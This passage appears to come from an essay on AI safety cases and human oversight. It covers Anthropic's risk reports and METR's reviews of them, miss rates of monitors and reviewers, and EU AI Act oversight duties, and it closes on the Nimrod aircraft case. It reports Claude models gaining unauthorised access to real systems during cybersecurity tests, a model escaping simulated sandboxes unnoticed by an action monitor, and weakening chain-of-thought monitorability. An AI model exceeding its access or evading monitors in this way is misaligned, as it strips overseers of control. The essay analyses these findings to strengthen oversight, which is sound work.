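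These safeguards involve people at two points. Anthropic lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block an action, and people also look at some of what its automated monitors flag. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the report's cybersecurity content, automated filters pass about 50 trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) to researchers each week for manual review. The monitors don't cover all use of agents, and there are simple ways to disable them. Anthropic describes those ways only in the unredacted report.

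A safety case that relies on this second group of reviewers needs to multiply the share of harmful trajectories that the filters pass on by the share of those that the researchers catch. If the filters pass on 60% and the researchers catch 80% of those, together they catch 48%. Even perfect researchers would catch only 60%, so measuring the researchers alone would greatly overstate how many harmful trajectories are caught.

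According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic harm and downgraded the safety verdict the company gave itself in February. A developer that publicly raises its own risk rating gives readers some reason to take its ratings seriously. The change also shows that it would not have been safe to keep using the earlier rating.

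### What outside reviewers could confirm

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion without approving the argument for it. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its coarse questions and their framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

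By November, the disagreement was about whether the models available in July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers think this may have happened, though they agree that catastrophic risk from those models was low. A company can therefore be right about the current level of risk and still be late to notice that its safety case needs to change.

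Outsiders also depend on what the company lets them see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgment of the evidence, which adds another human judge to the argument.

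OpenAI describes its work more as progress towards safety cases than as finished safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to close monitoring of models that staff use internally.

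Google, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk that AI agents inside these companies start running without permission or control. METR limited the assessment to 16 February to 16 March 2026, so a reader in December can tell that it doesn't cover the newest models.

### When a claim should expire

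A safety claim should state in advance what would end it. Otherwise, people who have come to rely on the agent will decide whether each change matters, and they have a reason to say that it doesn't. For the code reviewers, the conditions might be:

| Event | Why the claim ends | What renewal requires |
|---|---|---|
| The company installs a new version of the agent or trains it further. | Its flaws may be harder to spot. | A trial with flaws from the new version |
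| The agent submits more than 10,000 changes a month. | At 12,000, the same staff would have under 17 minutes for each. | More reviewers or a cap on submissions |
| Eight missed flaws surface within the three months. | The average is probably above 2.5 a month. | New estimates of the miss rate and of the number of flaws |
| A missed flaw of an untested kind causes serious harm. | The trial gave no evidence about such flaws. | A search for similar flaws and a new trial |
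| 31 March arrives. | Something may have changed without anyone noticing. | A review of the whole safety case |

The figure of eight assumes that about half of the missed flaws surface within the period. If the true average is 2.5 a month or less, and flaws arise independently, eight or more would surface less than 4% of the time. A company that finds a smaller share of its missed flaws after release should set a lower figure.

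A finding can change after the first review, as Anthropic's did in 2026. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The incident was missed because the search was incomplete, not because anyone had misjudged the transcripts.

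Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about the scope of the search, but four known incidents are too few to test it well. Even if they had been a fair sample, catching all four would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%.

A claim can also assume that a safeguard is working when it has been off for months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. Any claim that relied on the filters during that time would have been wrong about those exchanges, however well the filters worked elsewhere.

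The last condition in the table, a fixed date, is for changes that nobody notices. Research in 2026 suggests setting it months ahead, not years. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The UK's AI Security Institute published both reports and discusses the consequences for oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

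The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any reasoning, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. As models can do more without writing, a monitor that reads their written reasoning has less evidence to work with.

In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. These figures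 therefore don't predict how often a released model would escape. But a safety case that relied on results from the earlier models could have underestimated its monitor's miss rate by a factor of three.

OpenAI expects models to keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. The trend affects human judges too, since they often see only what a monitor passes on. An open-ended safety claim is hard to defend when the developer expects one of its premises to weaken.

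Even the gap between collecting evidence and publishing it now matters. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

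These duties concern what overseers are equipped to do, and Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since participants in the experiments described earlier deferred to the model even though they knew it was sometimes wrong. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, but two people who tend to miss the same errors would satisfy that rule.

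Article 9 is closer to the logic of a safety case. It requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable for each hazard and overall. A provider that had measured its overseers' miss rate would be much better able to make that judgment.

Neither article is binding yet for these systems. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups.

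### The danger of false assurance

Critics argue that a safety case can reassure people without reducing the risk. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Engineers completed a safety case for it in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

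Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear when it presented the work as finished. The independent adviser endorsed it without checking it properly. So the safety case left many doubts that nobody had assessed or openly accepted.

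Some AI researchers have similar worries. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's argument that safety cases are bad for how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. A team that has to argue for safety may stop collecting evidence once it has enough to make the argument. Another group of critics understood the method to mean that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing.

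Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms apply to safety cases done badly. The criticisms apply much less to a case that engineers build up from the hazards and keep revising than to one that a developer writes to justify releasing a finished model. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have since rejected risk cases.

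The reply is persuasive about what a safety case ought to be, but a company under commercial pressure may not produce one. A decision-maker can at least ask how many doubts are unresolved, what each could lead to, and who has agreed to accept it, all of which was missing from the final presentation of the Nimrod work.
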